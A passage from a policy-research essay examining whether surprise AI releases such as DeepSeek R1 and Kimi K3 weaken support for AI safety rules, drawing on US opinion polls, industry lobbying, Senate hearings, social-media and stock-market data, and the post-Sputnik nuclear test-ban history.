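Later polls found much the same. Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* reports a nationally representative Gallup survey from 2025 in which 22% thought the United States was falling behind other countries in AI, 12% thought it was moving ahead and 34% thought it was keeping pace. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports a survey of 3,488 adults conducted on 22–28 June 2026, less than three weeks before Kimi K3 came out. In that survey, 36% said China was more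 advanced, 12% said the United States was, 18% called the two equal and 33% were not sure. More than half of respondents therefore already thought China had at least caught up with the United States, which is what Kimi K3 was supposed to have revealed.

If the race model described voters, people who don't think their country is ahead would be the least willing to give up speed for safety. Most Americans don't think the United States is ahead, yet Americans support safety rules by wide margins. They may not regard second place as a disaster, or they may not connect AI safety to competition with China.

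### What a question asks people to give up

Polls get very different results depending on whether respondents are asked to give something up for a lead over China. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) draws on a survey of 2,000 Americans in spring 2025. One question asked them to rate the importance of American leadership from 0 to 10, without mentioning any tradeoff. RAND took the 72% who answered 6 or higher as a "resounding yes" to the idea that AI is a contest the country must win.

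Even when the question mentions no trade-off, measured support for American leadership in AI depends on which answers the pollster counts as support. Pew found that 43% considered American leadership extremely or very important, far below RAND's 72%, but another 34% called it somewhat important, bringing the total to 77%. Pew and RAND probably measured about the same level of enthusiasm.

In a survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, an organisation devoted to American competitiveness in technology, 79% said it was important that the United States have more advanced AI than other countries. In the same survey, 80% wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant slower development, while 9% wanted the fastest possible development with fewer rules. Most people evidently want both an American lead and safety rules, and choose the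 rules when they cannot have both. This finding is more credible than similar numbers from groups campaigning for regulation because the sponsor had no obvious interest in it.

Slower AI development is a mild downside, so questions that mention China are a harder test of support for safety. Two pollsters asked such questions. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reported a Fox News poll that compared a careful approach with rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. In April 2026, Change Research asked about stricter rules that might give China the lead. Other polls covered only safety and innovation, including the one in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) and a September poll of likely voters, *Trump and AI* (2026). Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) concerns independent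 safety standards for AI companies.

| Date | Source | Sample | What people chose between | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Vigers and Lall, Gallup | Nationally representative adults | Safety rules even if slower, or speed with fewer rules | 80% to 9% |
| 12–15 December 2025 | Balara, Fox News | 1,001 registered voters | A careful approach, or rapid advance to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% to 20% |
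| 3–7 April 2026 | Swartz, Change Research | 2,702 registered voters | Stricter rules even if China may take the lead, or no stricter rules | Majority for stricter rules |
| 15–18 May 2026 | Balara, Fox News | 1,002 registered voters | Protecting the public, or promoting innovation | 80% to 19% |
| 15–16 September 2026 | *Trump and AI* | 1,007 likely voters | Safety, or innovation | 76% to 12% |
| Released 30 September 2026 | Quinnipiac University | Adults nationwide | Support or oppose independent safety standards, even if slower | 86% to 9% |

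The first of the two Fox News polls mentioned China and the second did not, yet the split was practically the same. This suggests that merely naming China changes few people's answers, although Claude Mythos also appeared between the two polls and could have hidden a small effect.

Support for AI safety regulation is weaker when slowing down means falling behind. In mid-September 2026, two months after the release of Kimi K3, a Politico poll found that 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that the same respondents were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind to reduce that risk. Trump's voters were particularly keen to keep a lead. *Trump and AI* found that same week that likely voters favored safety over innovation by 76% to 12%.

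Kimi K3's release could explain why polls found a majority for rules in April and an even split by September, but the difference in question wording is a more likely explanation. Change Research asked about stricter rules, which people may imagine having few drawbacks, whereas Politico asked about slowing down. Two weeks after the Politico poll, Quinnipiac found that 30% wanted American companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. Those results are hard to reconcile with a public shift towards favoring faster development.

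The parties also differ more when China comes up. In Gallup's poll, which mentioned slower development but not China, 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans wanted to maintain safety rules. Pew found that 54% of Republicans but only 34% of Democrats considered American leadership extremely or very important. In April's Change Research poll, more Republicans supported regulation than opposed it even at the risk of losing the lead, though they were less favourable than Democrats or independents. A politician who wants to turn Republican voters against a safety bill therefore has a reason to talk about China, even if the argument doesn't persuade most of them.

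A poll's sponsor can bias its results in either direction. In *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis* (2026), Blue Rose Research asked 6,594 people to choose between helping workers who lose their jobs to AI and helping American companies outcompete the world. The second option included a warning that companies might "profit while eliminating jobs in the US", and it lost by 58% to 20%. The Human Artistry Campaign, whose members include musicians and writers worried that AI will replace them, sponsored the survey reported in Jones's *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (2026). Both results agree with Gallup's, but neither would be strong evidence on its own.

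### What polls miss about a shock

The best evidence would be the same question about safety rules, asked of similar samples shortly before and after a surprise release. None of these pollsters published such a comparison. Change Research came close, but its 2025 question was about companies becoming less competitive and its 2026 question was about China taking the lead. Fox News also changed its wording.

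Pollsters have repeated only broader questions. Quinnipiac asked in March and September 2026 whether AI would do more good or harm in people's daily lives. Claude Mythos and Kimi K3 both came out between the two polls, but the answers hardly changed. In September, 53% expected more harm and 34% more good. The British firm Public First asks every year whether AI will make society better or worse. *People around the world see a winner on AI* (2026) reports that 39% of Americans said better and 34% worse in 2024, compared with 40% and 36% in 2025. These polls suggest that opinion about AI changes slowly, although people could change their minds about how to regulate AI while keeping the same view of it in general.

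Comparisons between different pollsters are less reliable, but they show no sign of a jump after Kimi K3 either. In January 2026, Blue Rose found that 57% thought AI was advancing too fast, or 67% excluding the 15% who were not sure. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) covers a late September poll of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, in which 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. In the same poll, about eight in ten rated keeping AI under human control as an extremely or very important government priority, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026). Slightly under half said the same of competing with China, close to the 43% in Pew's similar question before Kimi K3.

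All these questions ask people about a subject that most of them rarely raise themselves. In Puck's *July 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026), only 4% of voters named AI as the first or second most important issue facing the country. Blue Rose ranked it 29th of 39 issues early in the year, although no other issue had gained as much importance over the previous 12 months. By the autumn, Quinnipiac University's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) found that 71% preferred candidates who supported stricter AI guardrails. But choosing between two otherwise identical candidates doesn't require voters to give up anything else they want. Very few people will change their vote over a testing requirement if they care more about prices.

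Voters also have no obvious party to turn to on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted Democrats more to handle it, 21% trusted Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. President Trump resisted calls for a slowdown, arguing that China would gain an advantage, even though 67% disapproved of his handling of AI. *More voters sour on Trump's defiant populism* (Zapler, 2026) listed AI, tariffs and the Iran war among the issues on which he had taken positions at odds with voters.

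Legislators' views may also differ from those of their voters. In the seven-country experiment, people with high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs preferred safety to innovation less strongly than other respondents did. Nearly all members of Congress fit that description, and they hear far more than the average voter about how China is doing. In 2025, most voters told pollsters they wanted safety rules while Congress debated whether to stop the states from making any. If a surprise release does weaken a safety provision, it is more likely to have changed the minds of policymakers in Washington than those of voters.

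## Race arguments in hearings, lobbying and the press

By the time DeepSeek released R1, technology companies had been telling legislators in Washington for nearly seven years that regulation would help China overtake the United States. The release gave a new example to people who already made that argument, and also to supporters of government testing. There is much less evidence that it created a new argument or led anyone to change sides.

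### The race argument before DeepSeek

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American fears of losing an AI race to 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. That year Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", a crash programme to build AI that matches people at most tasks. He said OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

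Companies soon used the argument against regulation. In April 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting facial recognition could make American companies fall behind Chinese ones. His notes for the hearing, which a news photographer captured, included a similar answer on antitrust: "break up strengthens Chinese companies". The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, documented the argument in several more campaigns. In 2021 a trade association whose members included Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook published a paper warning that new antitrust bills could endanger national security. Twelve former security officials sent a similar letter, and Politico found that all of them had ties to organisations funded by or linked to big technology companies. In 2022 the US Chamber of Commerce made much the same argument about a federal privacy bill.

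None of these proposals dealt with the safety of frontier models, and no Chinese AI release prompted the campaigns. Companies seem to have used the argument against whichever rule they faced. The argument didn't always work. In July 2021 President Biden signed an order on competition stating that tolerating monopolies at home was no answer to monopolies abroad. China was also tightening antitrust enforcement against Alibaba and Tencent, which made it harder to claim that Chinese companies could operate without restrictions.

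Opponents of California's SB 1047 brought the race argument to AI safety legislation in 2024. The bill would have required companies to test their most powerful models before release. Andreessen Horowitz, Marc Andreessen's investment firm, paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The foreign policy magazine Responsible Statecraft reported that opponents also made conventional economic arguments about innovation, and it judged the national security argument especially potent in national politics. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. Because opponents made several arguments, it is unclear from the veto how much the China argument contributed.

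Race arguments were also common in the last days before the panic. In his farewell address on 15 January 2025, which Abiri cites, Biden called for safeguards on AI and said that America, not China, must lead its development. On 21 January, the day after R1 came out and six days before the panic, Alexandr Wang of the data company Scale AI told President Trump in a full-page newspaper advertisement that "America Must Win the AI War".

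Transformer has a stake in this history. Its main funder, Coefficient Giving, is a foundation concerned with catastrophic risks that has also funded think tanks involved in the debate over chip controls. The article argues that the race is largely a fiction. But most of its evidence is public statements with dates, which readers can check.

### Six Senate hearings

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied how senators and witnesses discussed AI before DeepSeek, using six AI oversight hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. The hearings included 21 witnesses and about 15 hours of testimony. Leach grouped the witnesses by the interest they represented and passages from the hearings by theme. Three ideas recurred: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that American AI companies serve the country's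 interests and values. Leach calls the third "AI nationalism" and found that both industry witnesses and senators invoked it frequently.

This theme is broader than the race argument, as three of Leach's examples show. William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, came closest to the race argument when he asked senators to balance national security and the abuse of AI against "preserving the U.S. lead". Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, worried that Chinese AI would reinforce the values of the Communist Party and wanted AI that strengthened open societies, a view that could easily lead someone to support regulation. Rijul Gupta, whose company Deep Media works on detecting faked media, warned that copying China's state-driven rules would harm the public. His warning is almost the reverse of the race argument, which assumes that Chinese developers face fewer rules than American ones.

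Leach published representative quotations rather than counts, so the study cannot show how much of the testimony consisted of appeals to competition with China. It does show that such appeals were familiar in the Senate before DeepSeek released R1, and that Democrats as well as executives made them. The study provides a baseline only for that release, because all six hearings took place after ChatGPT had already made AI a higher priority.

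Speakers were blunter at a Senate hearing on AI competitiveness in May 2025, which Abiri also cites. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, said that "America has to beat China in the AI race", and Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, said "we want to win against China". In his testimony, Altman asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down".

DeepSeek may have sharpened the tone, but so may other changes. Control of the Senate had passed from Democrats to Republicans between the earlier hearings and May 2025. The earlier series was also about oversight, while the later hearing was about competitiveness, where rivals are more likely to come up. A fair test would compare the same committee on the same subject shortly before and after R1, which Leach's material doesn't allow because it stops in 2024.

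### What three companies asked for

The White House soon gave companies an opportunity to use DeepSeek's release in their lobbying. In February 2025 it invited comments on a planned AI Action Plan, with a deadline of 15 March, according to Just Security. The White House (2025) published more than 10,000 of them. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are not a representative sample of the commenters, but their submissions are comparable because all three companies were answering the same request within weeks of the release.

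OpenAI (2025) wrote that R1 was no better than several American models and mattered mainly as "a gauge of the state of this competition", but still concluded that the American lead was "not wide and is narrowing". Its first request was that the federal government preempt state rules on frontier model security for companies that joined a voluntary federal testing partnership. OpenAI counted 781 AI-related bills introduced in the states that year and argued that they would benefit China, because states could enforce their laws more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones. Its example of a state rule to preempt was SB 1047, which Newsom had already vetoed.

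OpenAI also wanted a worldwide ban on chips from the Chinese company Huawei, faster construction of data centres, and confirmation that copyright law lets developers train models on published works. OpenAI wrote that "the race for AI is effectively over" if Chinese developers could use any data they liked and Americans could not. Transformer counted more than 30 mentions of China in the submission, but OpenAI named DeepSeek only eight times.

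Anthropic (2025) used R1 to argue for testing AI models. Its researchers had found that R1 answered most questions about making biological weapons, even when the wording was clearly malicious. Anthropic did not consider R1 capable enough to threaten national security, but it argued that the government should be able to test future models quickly, whether foreign or domestic. It asked the administration to keep the AI Safety Institute, later renamed CAISI. Anthropic also wanted tighter export controls, including on Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for sale to China. The H20 is weaker than the best chips for initial training but very good at generating text. The Decoder explained that developers need large amounts of generated text for reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind models like R1.

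Google (2025) was milder, writing that America led the world in AI but that "our lead is not assured". Its requests centred on copyright and on export rules that it feared would put American cloud companies at a disadvantage. Google's own summary listed investment in AI first, including policy changes to meet rising energy demand. Maginative's *Google Pushes for Pro-Innovation AI Policy* contrasted this emphasis on economic growth with OpenAI's picture of a geopolitical battle.

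OpenAI and Anthropic differed over safety rules, but less than their language suggests. Both wanted the government to be able to test foreign models, and neither asked for an immediate legal duty on American developers. Anthropic wanted the government to first build the capacity to gather evidence of critical national security risks, then make tests compulsory if the evidence showed such risks. OpenAI wanted participation to remain voluntary and to replace state rules. Among American governments, only the states were then close to imposing binding duties on frontier developers, so only OpenAI's request could have weakened a safety provision.

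Most of these requests predated the shock. OpenAI said its proposals came from its Economic Blueprint, a policy paper it first published a week before R1's release, except for those on copyright, which it had updated. In the copyright section, OpenAI also wrote that fair use, the doctrine that permits some unlicensed copying, had become more important after "recent events in the PRC". Copyright is therefore the request that DeepSeek is most likely to have changed, and it isn't a safety provision. To support compulsory testing, Anthropic cited one of its own essays from before the panic. Axios' *How tech is weighing in on Trump 2.0's AI stance* (2025) reports that preemption was a common request across the industry, including from IBM. This fits Kingdon's theory that people attach existing proposals to new problems.

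### The argument after the panic

DeepSeek did lead some politicians to ask for more testing. In June 2025 Anthropic's Jack Clark told a House committee that DeepSeek's systems carried the same risks of misuse as American ones without the precautions companies like Anthropic took. Clark (2025) added that the main intervention Anthropic could detect made the models conform to Communist Party doctrine. Representative Haley Stevens followed up in writing, asking how Congress could "require or incentivize safety evaluations of foreign AI systems" (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025). A rule covering only foreign models would put no duty on American developers, so her request was closer to redirecting safety regulation than to strengthening it.

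People continued to cite competition with China in support of opposite policies. At an event that September, Dario Amodei called selling advanced chips to China "mortgaging our future as a country". Lisa Su, who runs the chipmaker AMD, accepted some controls but saw an opportunity to spread American technology abroad. Cruz argued that beating China should take priority over regulation, according to Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025). At a congressional hearing in 2026, the technology policy expert Dmitri Alperovitch said "we are in a race, and the stakes could not be higher", according to the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up*. Such language was therefore already routine when Kimi K3 came out.

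Spending on the race argument also grew after the DeepSeek panic. In 2025, the American Edge Project, which Meta funds, ran television and Facebook advertisements about the race with China. That August, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a political fund that raised over $100 million to support candidates friendly to AI and oppose policies that might help China gain "global AI superiority". DeepSeek may have made donors more willing to give, but so may the hundreds of state bills that directly threatened the same companies and would have done so without any Chinese release.

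### How long people talked about DeepSeek

The best count of attention comes from *Group Dynamics of Engagement with AI Topics on Bluesky* (Huynh, Tian and Rodríguez, 2026), which tracked weekly mentions of five families of models in posts from 17 communities on the social network between January 2025 and August 2026. Six of the communities had an interest in AI, for or against, and 11 were academic disciplines. Mentions of DeepSeek had the highest peak of the five, then fell to a low, flat level and never came close to recovering. The burst was over by 1 March, about a month after its peak.

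Huynh and colleagues took 27 January as the day of greatest public attention to R1, based on app rankings, the stock market and press coverage. In ten of the 11 communities with enough data for a reliable estimate, posting peaked between 1.3 and 1.6 days later, roughly eight days after R1's release on 20 January. AI researchers, computer scientists and engineers posted slightly more soon after the release, while communities further from the subject stayed quiet until the following week. This supports the view that the panic mainly surprised non-specialists.

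The researchers adapted an epidemic model to separate the effect of the news from the influence of other users. A user who hasn't yet posted about DeepSeek starts to do so at the rate β*e* + μ, where *e* is the number of active posters the user follows, β is the influence of each one, and μ is the effect of news from outside the network. R₀ measures whether posting can spread from user to user. If R₀ is above 1, posting can grow without fresh news, and if it is below 1, posting dies out.

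Among political scientists, μ rose to about 110 times its normal level on 27 January, while R₀ at the peak was 1.28. Among economists, μ rose 342-fold but R₀ was only 1.03, so their discussion had little momentum of its own. Activists for and against AI reacted almost equally strongly to the news, but the supporters' discussion peaked more than a day after the opponents' and faded more slowly, with an R₀ of 1.81 against 1.08. If the same happened among lobbyists and legislators, supporters of faster development would have kept citing the release after their opponents had stopped. This inference is tentative because the two activist groups had fewer than 1,000 users combined.

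Counts of posts have other limits. A post that mocked DeepSeek counted the same as one that called for a new law, and Bluesky users are not typical of the public or of Congress. Only 4% of the political scientists mentioned DeepSeek in January and February. Falling mentions also did not mean that people had stopped using DeepSeek. In testimony that April, Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, reported that people had used its chatbot more than 800 million times in March. The study did not track Kimi, so it provides no comparison with 2026.

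Nobody appears to have published a similar series for newspapers or for speeches in Congress. A useful one would count mentions of DeepSeek separately from race arguments, because the two probably followed different trends. Mentions of DeepSeek on Bluesky had faded by March 2025, but politicians and witnesses were still talking about a race with China in May and September of that year and again the following year. Someone who searched only for the model's name would therefore conclude that the shock had passed. Race arguments also date back to 2018, so someone who counted only those might wrongly attribute them to DeepSeek.

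### Share prices after R1 and Kimi K3

Stock price changes are a rough measure of how much a release surprised investors. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3* (Taboga, 2026) compares price changes around the two releases.

| Index or company | 24–27 January 2025 (R1) | 15–17 July 2026 (Kimi K3) |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500, large US companies | −1.5% | −1.5% |
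| Nasdaq 100, mostly technology | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| SOX, semiconductor companies | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet, Google's parent | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| MiniMax, a Chinese AI developer | no data | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI, a Chinese AI developer | no data | −35.1% |

Each figure is the change from the closing price on the first day to the closing price on the last. The first period covers one trading day, from Friday's close to Monday's, and the second covers two. Taboga based the dates on market commentary. Prices moved several days after R1's release but almost immediately after Kimi K3's, perhaps because investors were watching Chinese developers closely by 2026.

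Investors were probably reacting to different news in the two S&P 500 falls, although the falls look identical. R1's price for generated text was $2.19 per million tokens (fragments of words), against $60 for OpenAI's o1-preview. If good models could be that cheap, AI companies might need far fewer chips. That would explain why Nvidia fell so far. Kimi K3 cost $15 per million tokens, half the price of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol but well above several slightly weaker models. Taboga reads K3's release as news that another company could compete near the frontier at existing prices. The heaviest losses were among other Chinese developers without large additional businesses like those of Alibaba or Tencent.

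Nvidia's 17% fall mostly reflects what investors thought about future demand for chips, so it is a poor measure of how surprised Americans were by Chinese capability. An American company could have caused a similar fall by announcing an equally cheap model, without changing anyone's view of which country was ahead.

Other news also affected both sets of prices. Companies were reporting earnings in both periods, and in July 2026 investors were already revaluing semiconductor companies while the war between the United States and Iran escalated again. Estimating the effect of a release would require working out how each share price would have moved without it. Taboga did not attempt this and presents the figures as descriptive. A release's actual effect could be larger than the figures suggest if good news elsewhere offset part of it, or smaller if other bad news also lowered prices.

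A fall in share prices may still alarm politicians because it makes a technical event visible and attaches a dollar figure to it. But investors can sell within minutes, and a sell-off does not itself change any law. The S&P 500 fell by the same amount in both periods, so if market alarm drove legislation, R1 and Kimi K3 should have led to policy responses of roughly similar strength. Testing this requires comparing the bills, orders and votes that followed each release.

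## The United States after Sputnik

Sputnik has the most complete record of the six episodes, because historians can now read the minutes of the meetings where President Eisenhower and his advisers decided how to respond. In the year after the launch, Congress created a space agency and funded science education, and the defence budget rose. The government also agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons, which was the closest thing in that period to a safety provision. Sputnik played a fairly small part in the decision to stop testing.

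### A launch the White House expected

Sputnik 1 was a polished 184-pound metal ball, 22 inches across, with a radio signal that people on the ground could easily pick up. Both superpowers had promised satellites for the International Geophysical Year, a scientific programme that ran from July 1957 to December 1958. According to Cornell University Press' *Sputnik and the Race for Space*, Americans had assumed that theirs would go up first. Most Americans worried more about the rocket than the satellite, because a rocket that could reach orbit could presumably also carry a nuclear warhead to the United States.

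The government had plenty of warning. *Sputnik and US Intelligence* (Ryan and Keeley, 2017) recounts that the CIA estimated in December 1955 that the Soviets could orbit a simple satellite by 1958, and in March 1957 that they could do so that year, though it could not give a date. Nelson Rockefeller, one of Eisenhower's advisers, had argued in 1955 that the prestige at stake made this "a race that we cannot afford to lose".

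Eisenhower chose Vanguard, a slower navy project with a scientific purpose, over an army rocket that was nearly ready. He wanted to protect military secrets and avoid delaying the missile programme. He also hoped that a scientific satellite would establish the right to fly over other countries, which American spy satellites would later need. Four days after Sputnik's launch, the deputy defence secretary, Donald Quarles, told Eisenhower that the army could have orbited a satellite at least a year earlier.

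Minutes of the National Security Council (1957) for 10 October record the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, saying that the launch had not been a surprise. Quarles added, however, that Soviet long-range rocketry was more advanced than the Americans had thought. Detlev Bronk, the president of the National Academy of Sciences, worried that the whole scientific community would be drawn into a race to do everything before the Russians. Eisenhower told everyone present to defend the existing satellite programme in public. The reaction of Congress, the press and many scientists caught him off guard.

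### Who panicked

Historians disagree about how much the public shared the alarm. Robert Divine praised Eisenhower's restraint but faulted him for failing to convince Americans that all was well. Yanek Mieczkowski later argued that the great majority of Americans never panicked, and that politicians and journalists created the crisis.

The polls mostly support Mieczkowski. The social psychologist Donald Michael reviewed them a year after the launch, at a seminar recorded in *American Reactions to Crisis* (International Affairs Seminars of Washington, 1958). Gallup found that only about half of Americans were surprised by the launch. In Minnesota, 65% thought the United States could launch its own satellite within 30 days. The Opinion Research Corporation found that 13% believed the country was dangerously behind, 36% thought it was behind but would catch up, and 46% thought it was at least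 level. Michael concluded that any trauma had occurred in Washington, where officials judged public feeling by the newspapers.

In the Opinion Research Corporation's poll, the two groups who thought the country was behind add up to 49%, though most of these people didn't think being behind was dangerous. That total is consistent with a Gallup result cited by American Heritage, in which half of Americans believed the Soviets led in missiles and long-distance rockets.

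Lack of interest explains some of the calm. The pollster Claude Robinson found that 95% of Americans knew about Sputnik, more than double the share of voters who had heard of DeepSeek two and a half weeks after the panic it caused. Yet 40% of Americans had dismissed the satellite without serious thought. Eisenhower's approval rating did fall, from 79% in January 1957 to 57% in November, but the economy was struggling and he had just sent troops to enforce school desegregation in Little Rock. Robinson concluded that the decline had begun in the summer and that Sputnik had not deepened it.

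Concern probably grew as the bad news accumulated, so polls from the first weeks would not reflect the increase. In early November the Soviets launched a second satellite, weighing 1,121 pounds and carrying a dog. On 6 December the first American attempt failed when the rocket exploded just after liftoff on live television. The historian Roger Launius told Scientific American that by then people were justifiably concerned.

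According to NASA, the furor over Sputnik took several days to build, much as the DeepSeek panic came a week after R1. Some people had reasons to encourage it. Senator Stuart Symington called Sputnik proof of "growing Communist superiority" in missiles, blamed Eisenhower's cost-cutting and demanded an investigation. Lyndon Johnson, the Senate majority leader, opened hearings on 25 November. Both men were leading contenders for the 1960 Democratic presidential nomination. Defence companies and scientists could expect more federal money. Their alarm may still have been sincere, since the Soviet rocket was powerful and very few people knew how little else the Soviets had.

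### New agencies and a false missile gap

| Date | Measure | Sum or detail |
|---|---|---|
| 7 November 1957 | Eisenhower names the first presidential science adviser | A White House committee of scientists follows by 1 December |
| Winter 1957–58 | Higher defence budget | About $2 billion extra, roughly 5% |
| February 1958 | Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) | Takes charge of all military space projects |
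| 29 July 1958 | Law creating NASA | Both chambers pass the final bill unanimously |
| 2 September 1958 | National Defense Education Act | Eisenhower had proposed $1.6 billion over four years, mainly for science, mathematics and languages |

Several of these measures had earlier origins, as agenda theory would predict. NASA grew out of an aeronautics committee founded in 1915. Marion Folsom, the secretary responsible for education, recalled that the administration had decided before Sputnik to shift its education bill towards mathematics and science, because disputes over desegregation were blocking money for classrooms. Missile spending had already risen from $3 million in 1953 to $1.4 billion in 1957. The shock made these measures easier to pass and probably larger, but Eisenhower spent much of the winter trying to limit them. He remarked of a proposed lunar probe that he didn't think "we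 have an enemy on the moon", and he first wanted to keep the space program inside the Defense Department.

The strongest pressure to spend came from the Gaither Committee, which Eisenhower had appointed in April 1957 to study shelters. In November the committee went well beyond that task and recommended raising the planned number of American intercontinental missiles from 80 to 600, as part of a programme costing $3–5 billion a year. It warned that American bombers might be almost completely vulnerable to a Soviet missile attack by 1959. The findings reached the Washington Post in December.

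Eisenhower had good evidence that the committee was wrong. American U-2 spy planes had been photographing the Soviet Union since 1956, and the pictures showed a missile programme still in early testing, with no preparations for deployment. Allen Dulles advised him to reveal the flights. Eisenhower refused, to protect the flights, so he could not publicly disprove his critics' claims of a "missile gap". John F. Kennedy made the same claim during the 1960 presidential campaign, as spiked's *Sputnik* (2007) notes. According to the U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume III*, Soviet deployments of intercontinental missiles lagged behind American ones until the late 1960s.

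### The scientists and the test ban

Like a safety provision, a halt to nuclear tests would restrict American weapons laboratories to reduce harm, although the United States wanted the Soviets restricted too. The campaign for a halt began years before Sputnik. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb about a thousand times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb spread radioactive fallout over the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Fears of fallout led to worldwide protests, which Burr and Montford (2003) describe in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*. In May 1954 Eisenhower told his advisers that accepting a moratorium could put the Soviets "on the spot". The Soviets had been calling for a ban since the mid-1950s, and Adlai Stevenson, Eisenhower's Democratic opponent in 1956, also supported one.

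Eisenhower made little progress toward a nuclear test ban because the officials responsible for the weapons opposed it. The Pentagon and Lewis Strauss, the head of the Atomic Energy Commission, maintained that only testing would keep the United States ahead. *Eisenhower, scientists, and Sputnik* (Rigden, 2007) reports that when the president raised the subject in June 1955, Strauss and the physicists Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence all opposed a ban.

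Sputnik gave scientists more influence with President Eisenhower. On 15 October 1957 he met the Science Advisory Committee, which had had little influence since its creation in 1951. The meeting was scheduled before the launch, but the launch made it much more important. The committee's chairman, Isidor Rabi, proposed a presidential science adviser, and Eisenhower appointed James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He then moved the committee into the White House as the President's Science Advisory Committee. *Memorandum of a Conference With the President* (Goodpaster, 1957) records that on 29 October, before that move, Rabi's group was already asking for a study of a nuclear test halt, though it was not yet recommending a halt.

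The scientists argued for a test ban partly on competitive grounds. Killian, Rabi and the physicist Hans Bethe told Eisenhower that American nuclear weapons were better than Soviet ones and that a ban would preserve that advantage. Bethe led a panel on whether the United States could detect Soviet tests and what each side would lose by stopping. The president's committee reviewed the panel's findings and endorsed a halt to testing in principle, with one member dissenting.

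At the end of March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it was stopping its nuclear tests, which made Washington look like the obstacle to a test ban. Eisenhower and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, agreed with the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, to hold a technical conference first. At the Conference of Experts in Geneva that summer, scientists from both blocs considered how to detect explosions from air samples, sound, seismic waves and electromagnetic signals. They concluded that about 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric tests as small as one kiloton and 90% of underground tests down to five kilotons.

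Eisenhower responded on 22 August, the day after the experts finished, by offering to suspend American tests for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same. All three countries rushed to carry out final tests in September and October, and negotiations for a permanent ban opened on 31 October.

Fear of fallout and the Soviet announcement explain most of this. The U.S. State Department summary records that Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, considered the weapons themselves the real danger but believed that public opinion demanded an end to testing. Wang (2015), in *Sputnik Moments*, gives the satellite a larger role, arguing that Eisenhower used the shock to bring in scientists he knew were sympathetic to arms control. The two accounts are compatible. Eisenhower would have faced the same protests without Sputnik, but Strauss and Teller would still have dominated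 his technical advice. The new advisers would have had much less reason to take up testing if there had been no fallout.

Sputnik may also have helped by damaging American prestige. At the meeting on 10 October, Christian Herter, the acting secretary of state, expected that the American position on disarmament would be much harder to defend at the United Nations. Harold Stassen, the president's disarmament adviser, doubted that many countries would change sides, so this effect was probably minor.

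The moratorium lasted almost three years. Talks on a permanent treaty stalled over inspections, then soured when the Soviets shot down an American U-2 spy plane in May 1960. Khrushchev resumed testing on 1 September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin. Kennedy, now president, restarted underground tests two weeks later but hesitated for months to resume tests in the atmosphere.

*Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians*, a history of the negotiations, covers that debate in its chapter *The Negotiations Resume*. The decisive argument was apparently that a second Soviet test series, with no American tests in between, might give the Soviets an important advantage. Eisenhower had stopped testing partly because he believed the United States was ahead, and fear of losing that lead helped persuade Kennedy to resume. This is roughly what the race model predicts. Kennedy still worried about fallout and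 approved only those atmospheric tests that the laboratories could not carry out underground.

Sputnik had even less to do with the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 5 August 1963. By then the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments, and Kennedy wanted to discourage China and other countries from building nuclear weapons. The two sides failed to agree on a complete ban because Kennedy would have considered five or six inspections a year, while Khrushchev had suggested two or three. The treaty instead banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground. Burr and Montford consider it a significant success for public health that also made underground testing routine.

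### How far the comparison with AI holds

After Sputnik, alarmed American politicians mostly wanted the government to spend more and do more, partly because it was already paying for the rockets. None of the main measures that followed loosened a safety rule. Military contractors stood to gain from larger orders but would have gained little from lighter regulation. AI companies, by contrast, fund much of their own research and pay to comply with safety laws, so similar alarm gives them an argument for fewer rules.

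In the 1950s and 1960s, the race argument against safety limits came from inside the government. The Joint Chiefs of Staff argued in April 1963 that only "an energetic test program in all environments" could achieve or maintain American superiority. Their opposition in Senate hearings would have doomed a test ban treaty, so Kennedy had to accept conditions to win them over. But the Joint Chiefs worked for the president, while AI companies don't and can finance campaigns against politicians who regulate them.

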